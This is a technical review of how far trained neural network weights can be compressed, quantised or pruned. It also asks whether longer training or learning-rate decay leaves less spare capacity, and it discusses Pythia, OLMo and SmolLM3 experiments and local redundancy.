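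Fisher information, which is closely related to curvature, measures how much a network's predictions change when its weights move slightly. Its total over all the weights is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of a label drawn from the network's own predictions. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tracked this total while image networks trained on CIFAR-10. It rose rapidly at first, then fell once test accuracy began to level off, although accuracy continued to improve slightly. They interpret the fall as the network forgetting unnecessary detail. Networks that started on blurred pictures ended with a higher total, which they attribute to memorising labels case by case.

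Some later evidence is consistent with this interpretation. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) reports that networks trained on fewer CIFAR-10 classes had lower Fisher information. But Fisher information can also be lower simply because a network is more confident, even if it has discarded nothing. For a yes/no prediction with probability p, the Fisher information about the score behind that prediction is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

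### Whether training uses up volume steadily

Of these measures, only the local volume suggests steady use of capacity in a language model. But the estimator could easily miss a reversal. If half the weights, with typical curvatures, became completely free, the average curvature along a random direction would halve and the radius would grow by a factor of √2, so the estimate would fall by only half a bit per parameter. The true fall would be close to the total number of bits needed to specify those weights. The correction based on Adam should capture more of this fall. For Pythia, the corrected and uncorrected curves followed parallel trends, which makes a very large hidden reversal less likely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

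The evidence for reversals is stronger in small transformers. The LLC fell in the same stages across seeds, and in the second transformer many weights lost their influence at the same time. DeMoss and colleagues found a similar fall in compressed size during grokking, using a method that involves no sampling. The fall in Fisher information adds little evidence because the model's confidence also affects it. Together, these results make it unlikely that training only ever reduces the freedom of the weights, but they come from models with at most a few million parameters.

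Measuring both quantities on the same checkpoints would be a better test. Scherlis and Belrose suggest running SGLD at a series of temperatures and adding up the results to get a volume. This would be much slower than searching along random lines, but could show how far their estimates are from the true volume. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) relates the LLC to the length of a two-part code, so quantisation can provide a separate check.

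## Testing how far trained weights can be compressed

Anyone can compress a network and see how much worse it gets. If many nearby weight settings behave alike, the weights should withstand a lot of compression. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a dataset and record the trained network's loss on it.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable rise in loss.
3. Compress the weights slightly and measure the loss again.
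4. Compress more strongly until the loss has risen by more than ε.
5. Record the strongest compression that stayed within the tolerance.

The result depends on the compression method as well as the network, because each method can exploit only certain kinds of redundancy.

### Coding the weight file without loss

The strictest version of the test requires the compressed file to reproduce every bit of the original. Recent language models mostly store their weights in bfloat16, which uses one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a mantissa. The exponent gives the power of two at or just below the weight's size, and the mantissa gives the weight's position between that power and the next. For example, 0.15625 is 1.25 × 2⁻³, so the exponent field encodes −3 and the mantissa encodes the 0.25.

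Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, measured the entropy of the sign, exponent and mantissa of the 16-bit weights in several language models. The sign and mantissa together occupy eight bits and had almost eight bits of entropy, but the eight-bit exponent had only about 2.6. Only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents ever appeared. Their format, DFloat11, gives common exponents short codes and leaves the sign and mantissa unchanged. It reduced 15 models from 16 bits per weight to between 10.87 and 11.49 without changing their outputs. Llama 3.1 405B shrank from 812 GB to 551 GB.

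Random numbers allow the same five-bit saving, so the saving doesn't show that training left capacity unused. *LCT* (2026) reports that numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution have an exponent entropy of 2.545 bits in bfloat16 and a total entropy of 10.464 bits. The six largest groups of weights in Nemotron-H-8B, a trained language model, had exponent entropies of 2.58 to 2.70 bits. *ZipServ* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.57 to 2.74 bits for models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

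The skewed exponents follow from the shape of the distribution. In a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, about 30% of values have a size between 0.5 and 1, 27% between 1 and 2, and 19% between 0.25 and 0.5. Below that, each range is about half as common as the one above it. Fan and colleagues prove, without reference to what a network has learned, that any Gaussian centred on zero gives a single peak of this kind, so the most common exponents are consecutive. The seven most common exponents were consecutive in 99.6% of the 3,875 weight matrices they examined.

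Other starting distributions compress even better. If the initial weights are uniform between −1 and 1, half have a magnitude above 0.5, a quarter lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and so on. The exponent entropy is then ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2 bits, and the whole file takes about 10 bits per weight. An untrained network's file can therefore compress better than the file of any of these trained networks. The 10 bits that remain contain nothing learned, since the weights come from a random number generator.

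*NeuralZip* (2026) measured exponent entropies of 2.691 to 3.345 bits and proposes that the optimiser causes the exponents to concentrate on a few values. The Gaussian result shows that this concentration can occur without an optimiser, although training can change the distribution. Mixing layers whose weights have different typical sizes would also raise the entropy. Coding four exponents together saved at most another 0.429 bits per exponent, so this grouping revealed little further structure.

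A few very large weights can also raise the entropy. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) claims the opposite, based on an upper bound of α / (1 − 2^(−α)) bits, where a smaller α means that very large weights are more common. But the proof applies a formula for very large weights to weights of every size. For the Cauchy distribution (α = 1), the bound is 2 bits, but the entropy calculated from the exact probabilities is about 3.2 bits.

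The savings also depend on the number format. *Huff-LLM* (2025) cites earlier work that saved 17–33%, with larger savings in bfloat16 because it has more exponent bits. Float16 has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. Coding the exponents of the same Gaussian weights would save about 15% in float16 and 34% in bfloat16. Losslessly compressed size is therefore a poor measure of learning, which fits DeMoss and colleagues' finding that compression with bzip2 alone barely revealed grokking.

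### Rounding four weights by hand

Quantisation can reveal more because it involves changing the weights and testing whether the network still works. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues use a simple version in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They choose a range r and an even number n_q, and set the step between allowed values to r / (n_q/2 − 1). They then round each weight to the nearest multiple of the step, and clip any weight beyond ±r to the nearer limit. This gives n_q − 1 possible values, so log₂ n_q bits are enough for each weight.

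Suppose a linear model with four weights fits its data exactly. If its inputs are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, the mean squared error rises by the sum of the squared changes in the weights. With r = 0.8, rounding gives:

| Trained weight | n_q = 4 | n_q = 6 | n_q = 8 | n_q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −0.37 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.267 | −0.4 |
| 0.22 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.267 | 0.2 |
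| −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Rise in loss** | 0.189 | 0.037 | 0.017 | 0.005 |

For n_q = 6, the rise is 0.04² + 0.03² + 0.18² + 0.05² = 0.037. If the tolerance is 0.02, the smallest acceptable n_q is therefore 8, or 3 bits per weight. Choosing a different range doesn't help enough, because even the best range leaves a rise of about 0.035 at n_q = 6.

If the third input is always zero, the third weight has no effect, and the rise at n_q = 6 drops to 0.005. The critical n_q falls from 8 to 6 (about 2.6 bits per weight). The weights are unchanged, so a lossless coder would compress them to the same size as before.

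Rounding still doesn't show why a weight needs to be precise. In the earlier four-weight model, an error of a given size does the same damage whether the weights came from the rule, (2, 3, 2, 2), or from the die rolls, (5, −4, 3, 3). A grid that covers the die-roll weights needs about 5/3 as many steps as one that covers the rule's weights, but only because the largest weight is 5 instead of 3.

The dataset in the first step also affects what the test can detect, because a small rise in average loss can hide serious damage to one ability. Zhang, Sui and colleagues cite an experiment in which 8-bit quantisation reduced a small reasoning model's average score from 48.82% to 44.29%. The quantisation also covered some of the model's temporary internal values, so the loss of accuracy doesn't come from the weights alone.

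### How description length depends on the learning coefficient

Urdshals and colleagues connect compression to singular learning theory with a theorem about two-part codes. They compare the length of such a code with that of the best code for someone who already knows the true data distribution. For n independent examples, the excess length can be as low as

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

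where λ is the learning coefficient and m is the whole number from the volume formula. The construction works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution the network can represent is within a KL divergence of ε from one on the list.
2. They give each distribution a code of length log(total volume / V), where V is the volume of weights whose distributions are within ε of it.
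3. The sender picks the listed distribution closest to the best fit, sends its code, and then sends the data encoded with it.

V shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so the length of the code in the second step grows as λ log(1/ε). Using an approximate distribution adds about nε to the length of the encoded data. Setting ε in proportion to 1/n keeps this extra length bounded, and the code in the second step then grows as λ log n. A finer list would need longer codes to separate distributions that can't be told apart with only n examples.

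With a million examples, log₂ n is about 20. For the three two-weight losses in the previous section, the leading term is about 20 bits for the round bowl, 10 for the straight valley and 5 for the crossing valleys. If every weight in a network affects the loss as the two weights in the bowl do, λ is half the number of weights, and the leading term is about 10 bits per weight.

The theorem assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly, that the examples are independent and that no outcome has a probability close to zero. Language doesn't fit these assumptions well, although Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full context window of text as one independent example. The theorem also proves only that a suitable code exists, and nobody could compile the list of distributions for a large network.

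A less formal argument connects this result to rounding. A grid with spacing h divides the space of d weights into cells of volume h^d. If the cell may be no larger than the region in which the loss rises by at most ε, and n_q is proportional to 1/h, the bits per weight are approximately

log₂ n_q = (λ / d) log₂(1/ε).

This argument is weak because two regions of equal volume can have very different shapes. In the straight valley, with ε = 10⁻⁴, the acceptable region is 0.02 wide and 2 long. A square cell with sides of 0.2 has the same area but extends far outside that region. Keeping every rounding error within the valley requires a step of 0.02, so the range needs 100 steps instead of 10, and each weight needs 6.6 bits instead of 3.3. Because both weights share a grid, the one that has no effect uses as many bits as the one that does.

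### The Pythia experiments

Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. At each checkpoint, they searched for the range r that raised the loss least at each n_q. They then recorded the critical n_q, the smallest that kept the rise in loss within 0.5, and compared it with a sampled estimate of the LLC.

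Models became harder to quantise as their estimated LLC rose. Over a large part of training, the critical n_q followed a straight line against the LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, so the fit is very close. It doesn't cover the whole of training, however:

- The experiments use checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They leave out later ones because the original training runs appeared unstable.
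- The step-90,000 checkpoint is missing for the models with 14 million and 70 million parameters, because the quantisation method failed on it.
- The plots show some of the remaining checkpoints as transparent points, which the fits leave out. The paper gives no rule for choosing them.

The straight-line fits also don't match the formula. The paper's introduction describes the relationship as linear in bits, but the plots and fits use n_q itself, while the formula predicts that the logarithm of n_q should be linear in the LLC. The two relationships are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. If n_q rises from 20 to 30, for example, its logarithm at 25 is only 0.03 bits above the straight line between the ends. A high R² for one relationship is therefore only weak evidence against the other.

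The predicted size is a bigger problem because it is far too small. The LLC estimates are in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues describe as unrealistic for large networks. With ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so an LLC of 500 in the 14-million-parameter model would give 500 / 14,000,000, or about 0.00004 bits per weight. Even the coarsest grid in the experiment, with n_q = 4, takes 2 bits per weight. The leading term of the formula can't explain the measured values, so the terms it leaves out must matter far more. The formula also applies only as ε approaches zero, and 0.5 is large. If the loss is in nats, as is usual for language models, a rise of 0.5 means that the probability of the correct token falls to about 61% of its former value on average. The researchers chose this tolerance because the loss curves bent there, and other tolerances gave similar patterns.

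Training time could produce much of the correlation between the LLC and the critical n_q. In most of the models, the LLC rose smoothly during training, and the critical n_q rose too. Two quantities that both rise steadily will often fit a straight line closely, even if neither affects the other. Longer training could also make a network harder to quantise for some reason other than its LLC. Comparing several networks with different LLCs at the same training step would be a stronger test.

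Both measurements may also depend on curvature. If rounding errors are independent and spread evenly across each step, a step of size s raises a quadratic loss by about s²/24 times the sum of the curvatures. The LLC estimates used γ = 300 and nβ = 30, so a direction needs a curvature of 10 to contribute half its full value, and much flatter directions contribute roughly in proportion to their curvature. If most directions are that flat, the LLC estimate and the rounding test both largely track total curvature, and their agreement would be less informative about degeneracy. However, the loss may not be quadratic over weight changes large enough to raise it by 0.5.

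When Urdshals and colleagues set r to the largest weight instead of searching for the best range, the linear fits were worse. One extreme weight can make the grid too coarse for the others. If every weight is between −0.05 and 0.05 except for one at 5, a grid with n_q = 100 has a step of 0.102 and rounds all the small weights to zero.

They also tried adding Gaussian noise to the weights instead of rounding them. When the noise was proportional to each weight's size, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less of it, as expected. When every weight received the same amount of noise, there was no clear pattern, probably because the size of the weights changed during training.

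In these experiments, the estimated LLC and the difficulty of rounding rise together over much of Pythia's training. Quantisation is therefore a useful check on an LLC estimate, since a sudden disagreement between the two would suggest that one of the measurements has failed. But the experiments don't confirm the formula or give an absolute number of bits.

### Low-rank factorisation

Factorisation compresses a matrix whose rows and columns are combinations of one another. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (3, 6, 9) contains nine numbers, but each row is a multiple of the first, so we can store (1, 2, 3) once with the multipliers 1, 2 and 3. For a general d₁ × d₂ matrix, singular value decomposition finds such patterns and ranks them by strength. Keeping the k strongest replaces the matrix's d₁ × d₂ numbers with k(d₁ + d₂ + 1). Keeping 100 patterns shrinks a 1,000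 by 1,000 matrix to about 20% of its size, but keeping 500 or more doesn't shrink it.

Urdshals and colleagues factorised matrices in some of Pythia's layers, skipping the first and last layers and never choosing two adjacent ones. They recorded the fraction of parameters left when the loss had risen by 0.5. This fraction mostly grew with the LLC, so networks with a higher LLC were again harder to compress. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fraction levelled off late in training. That model's loss curves bent at a rise of 1 to 1.5, so a tolerance of 0.5 may have suited it less well. In the small models, most of the parameters are in the embedding tables, which were not factorised, so the fraction stayed close to one however much the other matrices shrank.

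Rank is also an imperfect measure of simplicity. A matrix that copies every input to the matching output follows a very simple rule, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But it has full rank because no row is a combination of the others, so any lower-rank approximation fails to copy some inputs. Conversely, a low-rank matrix can be built from arbitrary numbers. DeMoss and colleagues reduced this problem by combining factorisation with rounding and file compression.

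### Weights in use and weights needed

Pruning involves setting some of a network's weights to zero and measuring how much performance drops. The result depends on whether the network is retrained afterwards. Suppose a network outputs 2x by adding ten copies of x, each with a weight of 0.2. Setting one weight to zero reduces the output by 10%, so all ten are in use, even though a single weight of 2 would give the same output. Pruning without retraining therefore measures how many weights the current solution relies on. If the network is retrained after pruning, the remaining weights can adjust to compensate, and the result is closer to the number of weights the task needs.

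Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, asked whether training spreads a solution over all the available weights even when fewer would do. They trained image classifiers at several widths and pruned them without retraining:

1. In each layer, set the smallest 2% of the weights to zero.
2. Measure accuracy on a validation set.
3. Repeat until every weight is zero.
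4. Find the point at which accuracy had dropped by more than 5%, and record the share of weights left, which they call the effective density.

A wider network can represent any solution a narrower one can, with its extra weights set to zero. If training used only as many weights as the task needs, the number left after pruning would stay the same as the network got wider. The test on fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits is the clearest, because networks of every width were trained to the same loss of 0.2.

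| Width | Weights before pruning | Effective density | Weights left (approx.) | Density expected if the number needed were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1× | 23,920 | 70.6% | 16,900 | 100% |
| 0.5× | 125,600 | 50.7% | 63,700 | 91.0% |
| 1× | 266,200 | 43.3% | 115,300 | 43.3% |
| 2× | 592,400 | 39.0% | 231,000 | 19.5% |
| 5× | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 621,800 | 6.0% |

The expected densities use the standard-width network as their baseline. The widest network relied on about 37 times as many weights as the narrowest, although 16,900 weights were enough for nearly the same performance. Even after pruning, the widest network had more weights than the 2× network had before pruning. In residual networks, which add shortcuts around some layers, the density stayed between 53% and 55% at every width. Convolutional networks also relied on far more weights as they grew. For all four combinations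 of architecture and optimiser, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the number of weights relied on stays constant (p < 0.0001). Schoots and colleagues add that earlier pruning results for language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters are consistent with theirs.

Magnitude pruning can overestimate how many weights are in use, because the smallest weights aren't always the least important. A weight of 0.1 on an input of 100 contributes much more than a weight of 1 on an input of 0.1. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit can also change the order in which pruning removes them, even if the network still computes the same function. Schoots and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably misses the smallest working subset. A better method might show that the wide networks rely on fewer weights, but it would have to remove about 97% of the 621,800 remaining weights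 to match the narrowest network.

They explored three explanations for the spread. One is that weights that start small stay small and unimportant, which would fix the density from the start. In the first two layers of the fully connected networks, the smallest 40% of weights before training overlapped with the smallest 40% after training less than expected by chance, except at the smallest width. This is evidence against the explanation in those cases.

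They found more overlap in convolutional networks and concluded that initialisation may matter for those networks. But the reported overlaps reach 59%, which can't be a share of all the weights, because two sets that each contain 40% of the weights can share at most 40% of the total. The figures may instead be shares of one set, in which case the overlap expected by chance is 40%, not the 16% that the paper uses. The convolutional layers would still be above chance, but the last two layers would be below it.

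The second explanation is that wide networks learn different functions that need more weights. Schoots and colleagues compared which validation images each network classified correctly. The widest fully connected networks formed a distinct group, while the convolutional networks showed no clear pattern by width. This comparison doesn't cover other kinds of input, and the fully connected networks were all over 90% accurate, so their results could differ on few images.

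Third, wide networks may give separate features their own units instead of packing several features into each unit. Earlier measurements of unit activity partly support this, but the pruning experiments didn't test it directly.

A dense network hasn't necessarily memorised more than a sparse one, since a general rule and a table of stored answers can both spread over many weights. The number of weights in use also doesn't measure how many more examples the network could learn, because training may be able to move the same solution into fewer weights.

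Urdshals and colleagues pruned Pythia by removing randomly chosen attention heads, then trained the remaining weights for another 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate. The resulting loss curves were too jagged to give a reliable threshold, so they didn't compare the results with the LLC. Choosing the heads at random may have contributed to the jaggedness, because one selection can include an important head that another leaves in place.

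### What each test measures

| Test | Output | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Lossless coding | Bits per weight for an exact copy of the file | Number format and the distribution of weight sizes, which can look the same in an untrained network |
| Quantisation | Smallest n_q within the loss tolerance, or its logarithm in bits | Range of the weights and total curvature |
| Adding noise | Largest noise level within the tolerance | Changes in the size of the weights during training |
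| Low-rank factorisation | Fraction of parameters left at the tolerance | Simple matrices that have full rank, and layers that the test leaves out |
| Magnitude pruning without retraining | Share of weights left when accuracy falls past the threshold | Small weights that matter, and solutions spread over more weights than the task needs |
| Pruning with retraining | Loss for each share of weights or heads kept | New learning during retraining, and the choice of what to remove |

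## Testing whether longer training leaves less spare capacity

If training gradually uses up a fixed capacity, a model trained on more data should have less of it left. Rounding its weights or changing them at random should harm its performance more, because more of their detail carries information. Further training should teach the model less, or make it lose more of what it had already learned. Researchers have found signs of these effects in language models but disagree about whether the amount of data causes them.

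### Damage that grows with training data

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained language models with 30 million to 220 million parameters on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens. They then rounded the weights to fewer bits and measured the rise in loss. More training data meant more damage for a model of any given size, while larger models suffered less from the same amount of data. The results closely fitted this formula, with an R² of 0.97:

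rise in loss = C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

Here D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, P is the number of bits per weight after rounding, and the other letters are fitted constants. Since a and b were similar, the damage depends mainly on D / N, the number of tokens per parameter.

More data also improves the model before rounding, so the two effects compete. If the loss before rounding falls as B / D^β, with B and β also fitted, the damage starts to outweigh the improvement at

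D = [βB Nᵇ e^(P/c) / (aC)]^(1/(a + β)).

Each extra bit of precision multiplies this critical dataset size by the same factor. With illustrative values of a = β = c = 0.5, the factor is e², or about 7. Kumar and colleagues calculate that at 8 bits, more data would become harmful only with an unrealistic amount of training. For models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, they expect noticeable effects at around 5 bits.

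They suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so any change to them does more harm. The dataset sizes give some reason to doubt this. At 3.6 bits per parameter, their smallest model could store about 108 million bits, but even 1.5 billion tokens of text contain about 4.5 billion bits, at 3 bits per token. If the model was already full after 1.5 billion tokens, the damage must have kept growing for another reason. However, the model may have filled slowly, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store less when they see each fact fewer times.

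Kumar and colleagues also found that a model can tolerate rounding better even when it has less capacity. Models they trained in low precision behaved as if they had fewer parameters, so the same data should have left them with less spare capacity. Yet rounding these models after training did less damage, because their weights had adapted to rounding errors during training.

### Fine-tuning and random noise

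In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Fine-tuning is a shorter training run that adapts a general model to a particular use, such as following instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on conversations, it scored up to 3% lower than the other on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Its overall performance fell to the level of a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

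A model with 7 billion parameters showed no such reversal with up to 3 trillion tokens of training. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, which is consistent with a limit that depends on model size. But when Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its score on the new task, though it also made the model forget more of its earlier abilities.

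They also trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage to models trained on more tokens. Urdshals and colleagues saw no clear pattern when they added equal noise to all of Pythia's weights, so the first result may depend on the models or on how the noise is scaled.

Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also did more damage after longer pretraining. Springer and colleagues then chose the best learning rate for each new task. In their main experiments, with a 30-million-parameter model, very long pretraining eventually worsened results on the original text for four of six fine-tuning datasets, but on the new task for only two. A model with no spare capacity could forget old material or fail to learn new material, but forgetting was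 more common in these experiments.

A simplified mathematical model shows how this sensitivity can arise. It is a two-layer linear network of width d that learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. If every weight then receives noise with standard deviation γ, learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss after the noise by about

(2dγ² − σ)σ.

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 3 then reduces the loss after noise is added by 7.5, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Apart from a constant, the damage from the noise is 2dγ² times the total strength of the learned features. Doubling every strength would double that damage without the network having learned any more features, so fragility does not necessarily measure how much a network has learned.

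### The learning rate as a confound

The learning rate usually falls towards zero over a training run, so a longer run may also give a model more time at low learning rates. The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run, and Springer and colleagues acknowledge that each had a different learning rate. In their smaller experiments, every run ended at a learning rate of zero, but longer runs still spent more tokens at low rates. These runs used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate follows half a cosine wave down from its peak and is below a tenth of the peak for about the last fifth of the run. That is about 0.8 billion tokens in a 4-billion-token run and about 26 billion in a 128-billion-token run. Kumar and colleagues also used cosine schedules.

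*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) examined models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, was among the most informative because its learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens and then decayed. The error from rounding to 4 bits rose quickly at first, then stayed nearly flat until the decay, when it increased sharply.

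The flat period extended past 3,000 tokens per parameter, well beyond the range that Kumar and colleagues tested. The curve could also be flat because the model had filled up early, but then further filling could not explain the jump during the decay. Either way, rounding error is a poor measure of how full the model is.

In later stages of SmolLM3's training, the error at 3 bits fell when the model trained on longer texts, rose during additional training on reasoning, and fell again during fine-tuning. Further training can therefore make a model easier to round.

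Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens. They started the learning-rate decay at several points in the run and got similar rounding errors each time. When they repeated the experiment by Kumar and colleagues with cosine schedules, the error again grew with more data. With a constant learning rate followed by a decay, the error grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter one. The amount of data may therefore still have some effect, especially in small models.

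A quadratic loss shows why the learning rate could matter. If the loss is (h/2)w², where h is the curvature, a gradient step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηh)w, which shrinks w only if h is below 2/η. At η = 0.1, training is stable only in directions with a curvature below 20, but at η = 0.01 the limit is 200. A lower learning rate therefore lets the network settle in a sharper minimum, where the same rounding error raises the loss by more. Language models use more complicated optimisers, so this limit may not apply to them exactly. But in the 160-million-parameter model, total curvature was stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate decayed.

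Loss before rounding also falls during the decay, so another possible interpretation is that the model is storing finer information that larger training steps would have erased. Comparing models with similar losses helps to test this. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues compared two peak learning rates that gave similar validation losses, rounding did less damage to the model with the higher rate. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate also gave a lower loss after rounding to 3 bits than any of the decayed models, although the averaged model was worse before rounding. A model's performance therefore does not determine how precise its weights need to be.

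### Separating data from the schedule

To separate the two causes, an experiment has to vary the amount of data and the learning rate independently:

1. Train a model at a constant learning rate and save checkpoints at several token counts.
2. Copy each checkpoint and apply the same decay to every copy, using the same number of tokens. A decay that takes a fixed percentage of the run would again give longer runs more time at low learning rates.
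3. Round and perturb the weights before and after the decay, and fine-tune copies of both versions.
4. Repeat with other peak learning rates, model sizes and random seeds.

The results of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues already cover much of the rounding part of this design.

| Comparison | Rounding error if data is the cause | Rounding error if the decay is the cause | Observed rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
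| More tokens at a constant learning rate | Rises | Stays flat | Nearly flat in SmolLM3, slight rise in the 160-million-parameter model |
| Before and after the decay | Changes little | Rises sharply | Rises sharply |
| More tokens before the decay | Rises | Stays similar | Similar at 160 million parameters, slow growth at 70 million |
| Same tokens, higher peak learning rate | Stays similar | Falls | Falls |

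The schedule explains these results better than the amount of data does. But token count is only a rough proxy for stored information, since a model can learn a lot or very little from the same number of tokens. A more direct experiment would add random sequences to the training text. One model would see a small set repeatedly and could memorise it, while another would see new random sequences each time. Both would train on the same number of tokens with the same schedule. The code length of the repeated sequences would show how many extra bits the first model had stored. If stored bits make weights fragile, rounding the weights should degrade that model more.

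### Results from 2026

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) extended the argument to forgetting in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion parameters, and compared learning rates at the point where each model reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data. Higher learning rates caused more forgetting. Limited capacity may still force a model to forget some old material, but it doesn't explain why the amount forgotten depends on the learning rate when the model fits the new data equally well.

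Rofin and colleagues also measured how much random noise changed the predictions of checkpoints from five models. In SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus, sensitivity stayed flat at a constant learning rate and rose sharply as the learning rate decayed. Forgetting in SmolLM3 jumped at the same time. They say this evidence is correlational, so it can't prove that the decay caused these changes. They describe the more sensitive models as more plastic, meaning that they learn new material and forget old material more readily. A model with no spare capacity might also forget easily, but it shouldn't become better at learning.

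*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) includes experiments that pretrained a 60-million-parameter model with different peak learning rates and decay lengths, always on 192 billion tokens. Any difference between these runs in forgetting, noise sensitivity or rounding error therefore cannot come from the number of tokens.

Dremov, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, provide evidence that the amount of data still matters. Quantisation-aware training rounds the weights during training so that the model can adapt. They looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of tokens between ordinary training and this kind. The best share for quantisation-aware training was about

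e^(−6.73 / ln S),

where S is the total number of training tokens per byte of rounded weights. For a billion-parameter model at 4 bits, this gives 23% of a run with 50 billion tokens and 38% of a run with 500 billion.

The growing share of quantisation-aware training could mean that longer ordinary training makes a model harder to round. But the gains from ordinary training also shrink as it continues, so giving some of it up raises the loss by less. In Dremov and colleagues' fitted formula, more training of either kind always lowers the final loss, so extra data never becomes harmful. They also saved computation by letting the learning rate decay during quantisation-aware training instead of before it. One explanation is that rounding destroys some of the fine adjustments made when the rate decays at full precision.

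### Local redundancy as a measure of plasticity

Rounding and noise show how easily a model breaks, but not whether it can learn anything new. Measuring plasticity tests this more directly, but training every checkpoint on many new tasks would take a lot of compute. *Local Redundancy* (Cheng, 2026) therefore proposes a measure that needs no training.

In information theory, the redundancy of a set of models measures how many different labellings the set can fit. To calculate it for fixed inputs, we take the highest probability that any model in the set gives to each possible labelling, add these probabilities, and take the logarithm of the total. For one input with a yes/no label, a set containing only one model has a total of 1, so its redundancy is zero. If the set contains two models, one giving "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other giving "no" a probability of 0.9, the total is 1.8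 and the redundancy is log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits. A set that can fit either label perfectly has a redundancy of 1 bit. The full definition uses the inputs that give the largest value.

Local redundancy applies this idea to all the weight settings that a network can reach with one gradient step of size at most ε. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a real network, but Cheng estimates a lower bound:

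1. Generate synthetic inputs, such as pictures of randomly placed rectangles and circles.
2. Run the network on each input and draw a label from the network's own predicted probabilities.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss for these labels, without changing the weights.
4. Take the squared length of the gradient and average it over the synthetic data.

For small ε, local redundancy is at least ε times the average squared length of the loss gradient, with labels drawn at random from the network's own predictions. A gradient step of size ε reduces the loss by about ε times the squared gradient length, so one step can encode more about random labels when the gradient is large. Because the labels are drawn from the network's own predictions, their average code length before the step equals their entropy. The code length and the entropy cancel in the bound, leaving only the reduction in loss.

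This average is the total Fisher information of the network on synthetic inputs, so it can be low just because the network is confident. High curvature on the training data makes rounding more harmful, which could suggest that the network is full. High Fisher information on synthetic data is a closely related property, but it counts as evidence that the network can still learn. If a network has both, the two tests will give opposite results.

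### How well local redundancy predicts learning

Cheng trained an image network with 5.47 million parameters on a sequence of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Local redundancy and test accuracy both declined over the sequence, so Cheng removed the effect of task number before comparing each measure with average accuracy on the next ten tasks.

| Measure | Correlation with later accuracy |
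|---|---|
| Local redundancy | 0.089 |
| Distance from initial weights | 0.073 |
| Size of weights | 0.046 |
| Share of inactive units | 0.034 |
| Gradient size on real training data | 0.016 |

Local redundancy did best, but its correlation of 0.089 accounts for only about 0.8% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Some of that variation is unpredictable because some pairs of classes are much harder to distinguish than others. The measure may be useful for comparing large groups of checkpoints, but it is far too weak to show that a particular network has no spare capacity. It also correlated with forgetting, at 0.13, so networks that adapted more easily tended to forget more of the previous task.

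In a second experiment, a transformer with 2.26 million parameters learned to forecast measurements from one electricity transformer station and was then fine-tuned on data from another. Across 120 seeds, choosing the checkpoint with the highest local redundancy gave an average error of 0.1937, compared with 0.1952 for the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The standard errors were 0.0005 and 0.0006, so the advantage is small and somewhat uncertain. Local redundancy kept rising after validation loss levelled off. If local redundancy measures spare capacity, longer training increased spare capacity in this case.

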